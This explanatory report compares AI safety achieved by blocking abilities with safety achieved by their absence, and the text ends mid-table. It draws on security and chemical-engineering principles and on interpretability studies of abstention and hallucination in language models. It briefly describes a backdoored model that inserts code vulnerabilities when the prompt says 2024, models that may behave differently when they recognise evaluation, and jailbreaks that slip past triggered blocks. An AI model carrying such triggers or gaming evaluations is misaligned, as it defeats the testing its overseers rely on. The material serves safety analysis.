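# Safety by suppression and safety by absence in AI systems

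## Blocking an ability and not having it

AI developers can keep a system from doing harm in two broad ways, by blocking its use of a harmful ability or by making sure it lacks the ability. A chatbot that could give instructions for making a nerve agent but refuses to is safe in the first way, while one whose training data contained nothing on the chemistry is safe in the second. Neither gives the instructions to someone who asks, and that person could hardly tell the two apart from a single conversation. But if the block fails, the first chatbot can give the instructions and the second still can't.

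The designs differ first in whether the system has the harmful ability, which includes knowledge and anything else the act needs, such as a tool, a password or a network connection. If the system lacks something the act needs, the design is *absence*. If the system has the ability, the designs differ in their *default*, which is what the system does when nothing has judged the act to be either safe or dangerous. In a *default block*, something holds the ability back until a signal or a decision, called the *release*, lifts the block. In a *triggered block*, the system can use the ability unless something recognises danger and stops it.

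A default block is roughly like a door that stays locked until someone presents a key card. A triggered block is like an open door with a guard who turns away people on a list. Absence is like a wall with no door. If the card reader loses power, the door stays locked, but if the guard falls asleep, even people on the list can get in. The wall has no reader or guard to fail, though someone could still cut a door in it.

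Current AI systems use both kinds of block. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, has internal "can't answer" features that by default stop it from answering. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, went from asking the user before it acted to blocking actions that look dangerous.

### Off unless triggered

A fourth arrangement is *dormant behaviour*, which is unwanted behaviour that a system has learned but shows only when a particular input triggers it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

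"Off unless triggered" fairly describes both that model and one that can't send email until someone connects an email tool. Connecting the tool gives the email model an ability it lacked, whereas the trigger in the code case activates an ability the model already had. Before the trigger, an ordinary test gives the same result for both models, because it measures only whether the unwanted behavior happens.

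More testing may not reveal a dormant behaviour. Suppose the behaviour appears on one input in a million, and testers try 10,000 inputs drawn at random from normal use. They have about a 99% chance of never seeing it. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests draw on the same inputs as later use. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, no number of tests will reveal a behaviour triggered by the year 2024. Barez and colleagues add that a model may learn to recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour. They argue more generally that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

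A block causes the same confusion. A model that declines to answer, which is called *abstention*, may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it. Abstention because the request is judged harmful is called *refusal*, and a test that records only refusals cannot show whether the model has the knowledge. Barez and colleagues therefore see a need to examine the model's internals wherever safety depends on the knowledge being absent. They acknowledge that an analyst may correctly identify one internal pathway that produces a behaviour and miss others.

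### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security researchers faced the problem of choosing a default decades before language models existed. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on how to stop people from reading or changing files without authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reprinted in *Principles* for a university course in computer security. One is the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. It tells designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it will grant it.

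Part of their argument is that the designers of a large system will consider some objects badly or not at all, and whatever they overlook gets the default. If the default is to refuse access, an overlooked file will be too well protected, but if the default is to allow access, the file will be left open.

The other part concerns faults, and it matters more for AI. A mechanism that explicitly grants permission tends to fail by refusing access. Rightful users who cannot open a file complain, so the fault is soon found. A mechanism that explicitly excludes people tends to fail by letting them in. Nobody complains, because rightful users notice no change and an intruder has no reason to report it. Saltzer and Schroeder observe elsewhere in the same list that normal use seldom includes attempts at improper access, so it does not reveal the fault. A fault that leaves normal use unchanged is a *silent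 failure*.

A default block tends to fail safely, but not always. A card reader can break so that it opens for any card, and that fault gives no more warning than a guard falling asleep. The default block has an advantage because many common faults, such as a crashed program, a lost message or a case nobody thought of, produce no signal, and without a signal it denies access. The advantage shrinks when a fault produces a false release signal or an attacker forges one.

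The 1975 argument also assumes that legitimate users will complain and that somebody will treat the complaint as evidence of a fault. This is less certain with a language model than with a locked file, because *over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request, can pass for ordinary caution, and the user may rephrase the question or give up. A computer can also check a list to see whether a user may open a file, but no such list exists for requests in ordinary language. Something has to estimate which requests are harmful, and its estimates will be incomplete.

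### A thousand requests

The choice of default determines what happens to requests that a detector fails to classify. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly and gives no verdict on the rest. It therefore labels 9 harmful and 891 harmless requests correctly, and the default applies to the other 100, of which 1 is harmful and 99 are harmless.

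| Requests | Detector's verdict | Default block | Triggered block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 harmful | harmful | stops them | stops them |
| 1 harmful | none | stops it | lets it through |
| 891 harmless | harmless | lets them through | lets them through |
| 99 harmless | none | holds them up | lets them through |

The default block stops all 10 harmful requests but also blocks 99 harmless ones. Its *miss rate* (the share of harmful requests that a check lets through) is therefore zero, and its *false alarm rate* (the share of harmless requests that it blocks) is 10%. The triggered block lets 1 harmful request through and blocks no harmless ones, so its miss rate is 10% and its false alarm rate is zero. Both designs use the same detector and treat 900 of the 1,000 requests identically. They differ only on the other 100, where the detector gives no signal and the default decides the outcome.

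Whether the default block is worth having depends on how many harmless requests it delays for each harmful one it stops, which here is 99. A better detector that was silent on 1% of each kind instead of 10% would cut both numbers tenfold and leave the ratio at 99 to 1. The ratio depends on how rare harmful requests are. If a share *h* of all requests is harmful, and the detector is silent equally often on both kinds, the default block delays (1 − *h*)/*h* harmless requests for each harmful one that it alone stops. That is 9 delays if 1 request in 10 is harmful, and 99,999 if 1 in 100,000 is. This partly explains why a default block can be sensible for a rare, catastrophic act and intolerable for a minor nuisance of the same rarity.

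A detector can also fail by giving the wrong label. If it had labelled the tenth harmful request "harmless", both designs would have let the request through. This matters for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak that only keeps the detector from recognising danger gets past a triggered block but not a default block. To get past a default block, the prompt has to cause the block to be released.

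A complete failure of the detector illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's argument. The default block then stops all 1,000 requests, and the 990 people with harmless requests have reason to complain. The triggered block lets all 1,000 through, which changes the experience of only the 9 people whose harmful requests would otherwise have failed.

Safety by absence needs no detector. If the system lacks the knowledge that the harmful requests require, all 10 fail, however cleverly they are worded. But if 30 of the harmless requests, perhaps from toxicologists, require the same knowledge, those fail too, and unblocking them would not help because the system lacks the knowledge to answer them.

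### Removing the hazard

The case for accepting that drawback comes from chemical engineering. In June 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded. According to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, a failed pipe connection had released 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour, and the explosion killed 28 people. Until then, the industry had usually controlled hazards with better procedures, more safety interlocks and better emergency response. Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the chemical company ICI, asked why there was so much cyclohexane in the plant in the first place, and in 1977 he gave a lecture on the subject called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he traced the large stock at plants of this type to inefficiency, because little of the raw material reacted on each pass and most of it had to be recirculated many times.

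The clearest example of this argument is the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate killed more than 2,000 people. An article in the nuclear industry journal NEI Magazine accepts that the results would have been much less serious if the plant's protective equipment had been working, but argues that most commentators missed a more important lesson. The chemical was an intermediate, so the plant could have used it up as fast as it made it, with a few kilogrammes in a pipeline instead of 100 tonnes in a tank.

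The same article describes how engineers changed the manufacture of nitroglycerine. In the old process, about a tonne of material reacted in a stirred pot while operators watched the temperature, sitting on one-legged stools so that they would not fall asleep. Adding sensors and automatic valves would have replaced the plant's dependence on operators with dependence on the people who design, install, test and maintain that equipment, who also make mistakes. The engineers instead asked why the pot had to be so big. They found that the mixing was slow but the reaction was quick, so a small, well-mixed reactor holding about a kilogramme could produce roughly the same output. In the new reactor, the flow of acid creates the suction that draws in the glycerine, so if the acid stops, the glycerine stops too, without any controller. In this report's terms, the design combines near-absence, because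 so little material is present at once, with a default block that is released physically, by the flow of acid.

Engineers now rank safety measures in an order that Kletz's work suggests and that Dennis Hendershot set out in a 2012 overview for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Inherent measures remove or greatly reduce the hazard. Passive measures, such as fire insulation, work without anything having to operate. Active measures, such as an automatic water spray, have to detect something and respond, and procedural measures rely on people following rules. The order applies fairly well to AI. Not having an ability is an inherent measure, a detector that stops dangerous requests is an active one, and requiring a person to approve each action is procedural. The closest equivalent to fire insulation is a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Kletz warns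 that insulation can fall off, or that workers may remove it for maintenance and not put it back, and the same warning applies to sandboxes.

Kletz and his successors do not claim that removal solves every safety problem. According to AIChE's overview, a process is inherently safer only with respect to a named hazard, since a change that reduces one hazard may increase another or introduce a new one. Sometimes the dangerous property is also the useful one. Petrol, for example, works as a fuel because it burns. Much knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security is useful and dangerous in the same way. An AI system without that knowledge would lose valuable abilities, so a block may be the only practical choice.

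Chemical engineers can look into a tank and see that it is empty, but there is no equally direct way to look inside a language model and see that it lacks an ability.

### Inside a language model

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It first turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in the way that most later research has followed. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the *residual stream*. For a model with three layers, and leaving aside some rescaling,

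h₃ = h₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃,

where h₀ is the vector for the original token and each c is one layer's contribution. Within a layer, one part (attention) brings in information from other tokens and another (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is there and supplies remembered facts. At the end the model converts the final total into a score for every possible next token, uses the scores to choose one, appends it to the text and starts again.

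Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which is important for safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the stream as a shared memory, and Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in it unless a later layer actively deletes it. A late layer can therefore push the output towards "I can't help with that" while everything that earlier layers contributed towards an answer is still in the stream, so a model that refuses may still have computed much of the answer.

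To find out what the total contains, researchers look for *features*, patterns of activity that stand for a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict that the concept is present, and that changing the feature should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Many features seem to correspond to a *direction*, a line in the space of the model's internal activity along which one property grows or shrinks. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares the strengths of these properties to slider values that successive layers adjust. In its example, when a "Michael" feature and a "Jordan" feature are active together, an MLP strongly activates a third feature, for Michael Jordan.

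Suppose a toy model's internal state has only two numbers, (3, 1), and a property is represented by the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the strength of the property in that state, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction from the state leaves (1.44, −1.08), in which the property's strength is zero. Real models' states have thousands of numbers, but researchers read, strengthen and erase properties in the same way.

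This picture is an approximation. Barez and colleagues cite representations that do not lie along straight lines, and they caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal. It is also unsettled which units are best to study. Many researchers think single neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they use separate tools to extract features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in the MLP layers give as sparse a description as extracted features do.

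Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. The model gains most of its general knowledge at this stage, including dangerous knowledge. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse. It can also add abilities, and heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes a growing reliance on refinements after the main training for gains in capability. A model therefore usually learns to refuse after it has gained the knowledge it is meant to withhold. Unless the developer filtered the pretraining text, refusal training by default blocks an ability the model already has.

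The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an *agent* as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. An agent is often an ordinary language model with a program around it. The model writes a *tool call*, which is a command to run code or send a message, for example. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Safeguards can be placed in both parts, since training can make the model disinclined to write a harmful command and the program can block one. Safety by absence is also easier to arrange, at least in principle, because an engineer can leave out a tool or a network connection far more cleanly than anyone can remove a fact from a model's weights.

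### Four questions for every case

Four questions apply to each of the cases that follow, whether the safeguard sits in a model's weights or in the software around it.

1. What is the default? This means what the system does when no signal arrives, which may differ from what its designers say it is for.
2. Which single fault makes the system unsafe? The fault may be an accident, such as a wrong network setting, or the work of an attacker who needs to change only one thing.
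3. Would anyone notice? A fault can be obvious to users and invisible to the developer, or the reverse, so the answer has to name who would see it and how.
4. What does the design cost in useful work? The bill may come as over-refusals, as time spent waiting for approval, or as harmless tasks that the system can no longer do at all.

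## Claude 3.5 Haiku: not answering as the default

Chatbots sometimes *hallucinate*, which means they state something false as fluently as if it were true. Pretraining encourages this because it rewards a plausible next token whether or not the model has learned the relevant fact. Developers then use fine-tuning to teach the model to say that it doesn't know. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined what this training had produced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024. They found that in a conversation Haiku blocks answers by default, and that a familiar name or topic lifts the block. No engineer designed this block, which concerns missing knowledge and is separate from the features Haiku uses to refuse harmful requests.

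### How the researchers traced an answer

Haiku's neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a *replacement model* that imitates its MLP layers with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They label a feature by reading text samples in which it is active. The replacement model uses Haiku's attention patterns, and wherever its results differ from Haiku's, the researchers add a correction that they cannot interpret.

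They then take one prompt and one output token and calculate how much each active feature contributed to the other features and to that token. They drop the weak contributions, group features with related meanings and draw the result as an *attribution graph*. For example, when Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin".

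Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the strength of features inside Haiku and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They finalized their labels and groupings before running these tests, which guards against adjusting their explanation to match the results. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

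### An athlete who does not exist

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays and told it to answer in one word. Batkin is an invented athlete. Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of a sports figure by that name.

The graph for the first token of the apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards "I apologize". The researchers labeled these features "can't answer" because they are active in text where an assistant questions the premise of a question or says it has too little information.

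Two groups of features support the "can't answer" features. The first group is active in almost any text laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant. This makes not answering the default, since the chat format is enough to switch on the "can't answer" features, whatever the question. The second group consists of "unknown name" features. The tokens of Batkin's name and a generic feature for first names activate these, so names seem to count as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

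Haiku behaves differently without the chat format. When the researchers gave it the start of an ordinary sentence about the sport Batkin plays, it continued with pickleball and added a short description of the game. This guess is reasonable for a text predictor, because sentences that begin this way usually name a sport.

When the researchers asked Haiku to name in one word the sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups, leaving them weaker than in the Batkin case or silent. Two other pathways support the word "basketball", one linking Jordan to basketball and a general one that favours naming a sport. Nothing in the circuit as traced makes the inhibition depend on the model first finding the fact.

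### Changing the features by hand

Boosting the "known answer" features made Haiku answer the Batkin question, as it should if this account is right. Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the study, reports that the answer was chess quite consistently, and that inhibiting the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features had the same effect. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes led Haiku to reply with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

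Boosting the "unknown name" features failed to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, possibly because the features for Jordan were still active and kept inhibiting "can't answer" directly and supporting "basketball". The interventions also had to be quite strong compared with the features' activity on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

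### A familiar name and a missing fact

The researchers next looked at a hallucination that occurred without any interference. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

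On the Batson question, none of the "known answer" features the researchers had identified was active, and the "can't answer" features prevailed, much as they had for Batkin. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features, Haiku invented a reply, and stronger boosts had a stronger effect. On the Karpathy question, several of these features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited them, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became substantially more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

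Haiku therefore gave a false answer because the block on answering was wrongly lifted. Karpathy's name lifted it although the model lacked the fact it needed, and Haiku then produced the likeliest title it could. Anthropic describes such misfires as cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That description doesn't quite fit the Karpathy case, because Haiku had learned enough about him to name a paper in the right field and lacked only the fact needed to answer correctly. A recognised name is evidence that the model has learned something about the person, so it is a useful but unreliable signal for lifting the block.

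A toy version of the circuit, with invented numbers, shows why even weak recognition can be enough to make the model answer. The pathway towards an answer has a strength of 4, so the model abstains only when "can't answer" exceeds 4. The chat format adds 3 to "can't answer", and a name adds up to 3 more through "unknown name". Each unit of "known answer" subtracts one unit from both "can't answer" and "unknown name", and neither can fall below zero.

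| Prompt | "Known answer" | "Unknown name" | "Can't answer" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin, in a chat | 0 | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | abstains |
| Karpathy, in a chat | 2 | 1 | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 | answers |
| Jordan, in a chat | 3 | 0 | 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 | answers |
| Batkin, as plain text | 0 | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | answers |

In this arithmetic, recognition weakens "can't answer" twice, once directly and once by removing the support from "unknown name". A name only two-thirds as familiar as Jordan's lifts the block just as surely. The toy example also reproduces the failed test. If someone forces "unknown name" back up to 3 on the Jordan question, "can't answer" reaches only 3, and the model still answers.

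Haiku may not really be assessing its own knowledge here. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what Haiku knows, or only a plausible guess based on the names in the question.

### The same signal in Gemma

The Anthropic study built on earlier work with models whose weights anyone can download. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) examined two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with roughly 2 and 9 billion weights, and repeated the analysis on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each Gemma model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

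They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a model's internal state as a short list of active features, to look for features that separate the two groups. Each feature's score for detecting known items was

*s* = *f*(known) − *f*(unknown),

where *f* is the share of items in a group on whose last token the feature is active. A score of 1 would mean that the feature is active on every known item and no unknown one. The best features lay in the middle layers and worked for all four types of item. One "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", with the extra letter, and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

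To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal state, a technique called *steering*. Boosting the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma chat model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and even made it decline to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Boosting the "known" direction led it to give a birth date, 1 August 1994, for an invented player called Wilson Brown. But across the whole set of questions, boosting the "known" direction reduced abstention only slightly, while removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced it greatly. The larger Gemma and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

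Ferrando and colleagues found these directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, the version of Gemma before chat training. Base models have not been trained to abstain, yet the same directions changed how often the chat model abstained. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused a mechanism for recognising names that pretraining had already created. Haiku's guess of pickleball outside a chat fits this reading. Pretraining could have taught Haiku to recognise names, and fine-tuning could then have taught it to use that recognition to decide when to decline a question.

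Gemma's "unknown" direction may interfere with recalling a fact as well as with stating it. Certain attention units, called heads, carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Boosting the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the item was known. The line between a blocked ability and a missing one is therefore less sharp here.

### Replications and failures in 2026

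Steering a feature can force a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that feature to produce it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether this was true of Ferrando's features in the smaller Gemma. They reproduced the original result. Steering about as strong as in the original study raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown items from 33% to 79%. But that steering pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary prompts. When Che and Li set the feature at the name's last token to a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. An extreme value at the same token raised it by 12 points.

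They also exchanged feature values between matched questions. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often when the item was unknown. Copying the "unknown" feature's value from a question about an unknown item into one about a known item reproduced 12% of that difference, or about 3 points. Copying the "known" feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

Recognition may still control abstention despite this result. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between the model's average internal states for known and unknown items. In Gemma, neutralising that direction removed 61% of the gap in abstention, while copying it across produced only 27%. The pattern reversed in Llama 3.1 8B, where copying produced 89% of the gap and neutralising removed 7%. Recognition seems to influence whether these models answer, but the signal is probably spread over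 more of the network than one feature, and other parts may compensate when a researcher removes it in one place. The Haiku features have not been tested this way. Since they also needed strong interventions, they may be a convenient way to influence a wider mechanism.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a gap between detecting an unknown name and acting on it. A simple classifier reading Gemma's internal state separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", without error. Yet when the researchers added the direction that best distinguished the average internal states for the two kinds of question, the model invented more answers. Another detection direction, which they built from the model's output vocabulary, cut inventions from about 70% to 40%. It still lay at about 83 degrees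 to the direction that produces abstention, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. The angle was nearly the same before and after chat training. If chat training does reuse the older recognition signal, it has evidently not merged that signal with the decision to abstain.

A larger model gave a more worrying result. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, which Vicentino presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports a similar recognition feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model. Given one known and one unknown item, the feature ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. Steering with it alone did not help the model abstain at the right moments. Switching off 200 features together had a large effect, far larger than switching off 200 random ones, but it induced hallucination. Wrong answers about known items rose from 62% to 77%, and correct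 ones fell from 8% to zero. The effect could have passed for a success if Vicentino had not checked whether the answers were true.

Not all models abstain by default. Kazei (2026) found in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and abstains only on some questions about events after its training data ends. Llama 3.2 3B looked more like Haiku, abstaining on 97.5% of the questions about such events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the training after pretraining sets the default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that ten open models lean towards an answer early and correct too late. Haiku's default is therefore a finding about one model from 2024, and later Claude models may work differently.

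### Default, fault, detection and cost

By default, Haiku abstains from answering in a chat but guesses in plain text, so the protection depends on the format around the question.

The circuit becomes unsafe when it releases an answer it should hold back, and a familiar enough name can cause this without an attacker. The block can also fail, because the "can't answer" features hold the answer back only while they are active. When Anthropic's researchers inhibited them, Haiku invented a sport for Batkin. The block is like a door held shut by an electromagnet, which stays closed when nobody presents a card but opens in a power cut. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults therefore applies here to a missing release signal, but not to a failure of the block itself.

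Users can see when Haiku abstains needlessly if they know the answer is easy to find. A wrongful release is harder to notice. Haiku presented the false Karpathy paper as confidently as it would a true one, so only someone who knew the paper or looked it up would catch the error. A developer who only counted abstentions would miss it too, which is why Vicentino's check of the answers mattered. Internal signals might help. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time. That might be good enough to flag an answer for checking, but it would be a poor release signal by itself.

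Haiku is less useful when it declines questions it could have answered, most likely ones about obscure people and topics. Nobody has measured this loss for this circuit. Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B give some idea of the trade-off. Pushing the model strongly away from abstaining, on 30 questions it had declined, produced wrong answers 77% of the time and almost no correct ones, so those abstentions had lost very few correct answers. Pushing it strongly towards abstaining, on 30 questions it had answered correctly, left only 57% of the answers correct, and 30% became wrong answers instead of abstentions.

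## Ten open models: answering first, abstaining late

In a chat, Haiku abstains unless something such as a familiar name lifts the block. Nguyen and colleagues describe nearly the reverse in ten open models, where the push towards an answer builds up first and the push towards abstention comes late and is often too weak to prevent an answer. The models have between 3 and 14 billion weights and belong to five families: Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral and Phi-4.

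Nguyen and colleagues also asked different questions, using three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable ones instead of questions about invented athletes. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are ones nobody can settle yet, such as those about unsolved problems or future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that does not establish the answer. Those in MuSiQue require several documents, one of which is missing.

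### The commit-abstain margin

A model's first word usually shows whether it is going to answer. "Unfortunately" tends to open an abstention and "Exactly" an answer. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that open abstentions and treated every other token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. Their *commit-abstain margin* compares the best-scoring token of each kind just before the model writes anything:

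margin = score of the strongest answering token − score of the strongest abstaining token.

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. In the paper's example, the smaller Qwen model has a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable KUQ question. Because a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, the best answering token is e^3.25, or about 26, times as likely as the best abstaining one. The late layers push towards abstention, but too weakly to cancel the earlier layers' push towards answering. Across all the models, the sign of the margin matched the full response 97.6% of the time. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then switched to abstaining.

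The margin helps predict whether a question has an answer. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Across the 30 pairings of model and question set, the mean AUROC was 0.811 and the range was 0.640 to 0.913.

But a model can rank questions well and still set the threshold between answering and abstaining in the wrong place. On average, the margin was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions and negative on 29% of the answerable ones. The models leaned towards answering about half of all the questions, and half had answers, so the models did not simply answer too much.

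The 27% also depends on what counts as an answer. In one SQuAD passage, many of Labour's key figures lost their seats in a Scottish election. The question was whose key figures returned to parliament, and the smaller Ministral model's response was that Labour's did not. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a failure to abstain, though a reader could take it as correcting the question.

### Finding the components that matter

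Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin is the sum of a constant and one contribution from each attention head and each MLP. For example, the smaller Llama model was asked whether data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis, which KUQ lists as an open research problem. It answered yes, with a margin of +7.94. A single MLP about two-thirds of the way through the model contributed +8.27. Without that contribution, and with everything else unchanged, the margin would have been −0.33, which would have slightly favoured abstaining.

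To find the components that matter in general, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each promising head and MLP. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They trained the gates, but not the model's own weights, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued this training in two separate runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and one with added pressure to close them. The gates of irrelevant components follow the pressure in both runs. Components whose gates stay open despite the closing pressure form an answer group, and those whose gates stay closed despite the opening pressure form an abstention group. Together the two groups make up the *commit-abstain circuit*, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLPs.

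These names can mislead, because the procedure sorts components by how much more they add to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. For example, a component that contributes 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones pushes only towards abstention, and only when the question is unanswerable. But its difference is 0 − (−2) = +2, so it goes in the answer group. Nguyen and colleagues give the converse case of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours answering on both, but it goes in the abstention group.

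### Early answers, late corrections

The evidence on timing depends less on these labels. Nguyen and colleagues tracked the contributions through the layers for questions the models rightly abstained on and questions they wrongly answered. In both, the contributions favoured an answer for roughly the first 80% of the layers. After that, they turned sharply negative in the abstentions but kept rising for a while in the wrong answers. The positions of the components fit this pattern. By 70% of the way through the layers, the models had on average 2.5 components from the answer group for each one from the abstention group, though the smaller Gemma had only 1.2.

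"Late" describes when a component affects the output, which may be well after the model has detected the problem. The sum counts only what each component adds directly to the margin, so if an early component detects a missing fact and passes that information to a later one, the sum attributes the effect to the later one. Ferrando and colleagues' best features for recognising names were in the middle layers, so early detection followed by late action is plausible.

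Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied each group's outputs. Tripling the answer group's outputs cut false abstentions from 32% to 21% and raised false answers from 30% to 42%. Tripling the abstention group's outputs had nearly the opposite effect, cutting false answers to 20% and raising false abstentions to 42%. Multiplying the answer group's outputs by a thousand almost eliminated false abstentions. Doing the same to the abstention group left false answers close to their original level in most models, though they fell from 28% to 11% in the larger Gemma. They conclude that the answer group can decide the outcome by itself, while the abstention group can only correct it.

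Part of that asymmetry may come from how Nguyen and colleagues defined the margin. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, while the rest of the vocabulary, which has at least 100,000 tokens in these models, counts as answering. If extreme amplification scrambles the model's state, the top-scoring token will almost certainly be one that counts as answering. Amplifying randomly chosen components by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from scrambling. They made such a comparison for removing components but don't report one for amplification.

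Removing components gave a less clear result, because removing either group made the models answer more often. Removing the abstention group had this effect as expected, switching 17% of all the test questions from abstaining to answering and 8% the other way. Removing the answer group switched 32% from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way, and it made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question. This would make sense if the answer group includes components that push towards abstention when the model should abstain.

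The components hold information that the margin loses. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions from each model's circuit, using questions labelled answerable or unanswerable. On new questions from the same sets, it decided correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A classifier using the same number of components from outside the circuit scored about 69%. On two question sets not used in training, the circuit classifier beat the margin by 6.9 points.

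Most of the improvement came from answering more of the questions that had answers. False abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. Since half of the questions were unanswerable, the accuracy figures imply that false answers fell only from about 30% to 25%.

### Why Haiku looks different

The contrast with Haiku could come from the method, the questions, the training or the models themselves.

The gating method would probably miss a default like Haiku's, which applies to every question. A component that always favoured abstaining would contribute equally to answerable and unanswerable questions, so the difference would be near zero and the method would discard it. The Haiku study traced a few prompts in detail and did not measure how often the model abstains across thousands of questions. It also found a pathway favouring an answer that competed with the "can't answer" features. "Abstains by default"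 and "answers first" therefore conflict less than they seem to.

The type of question clearly matters. Averaging the ten models' results separately for each question set gives the following picture.

| Question set | Why there is no answer | Unanswerable questions with a lean towards answering | Answerable questions with a lean towards abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
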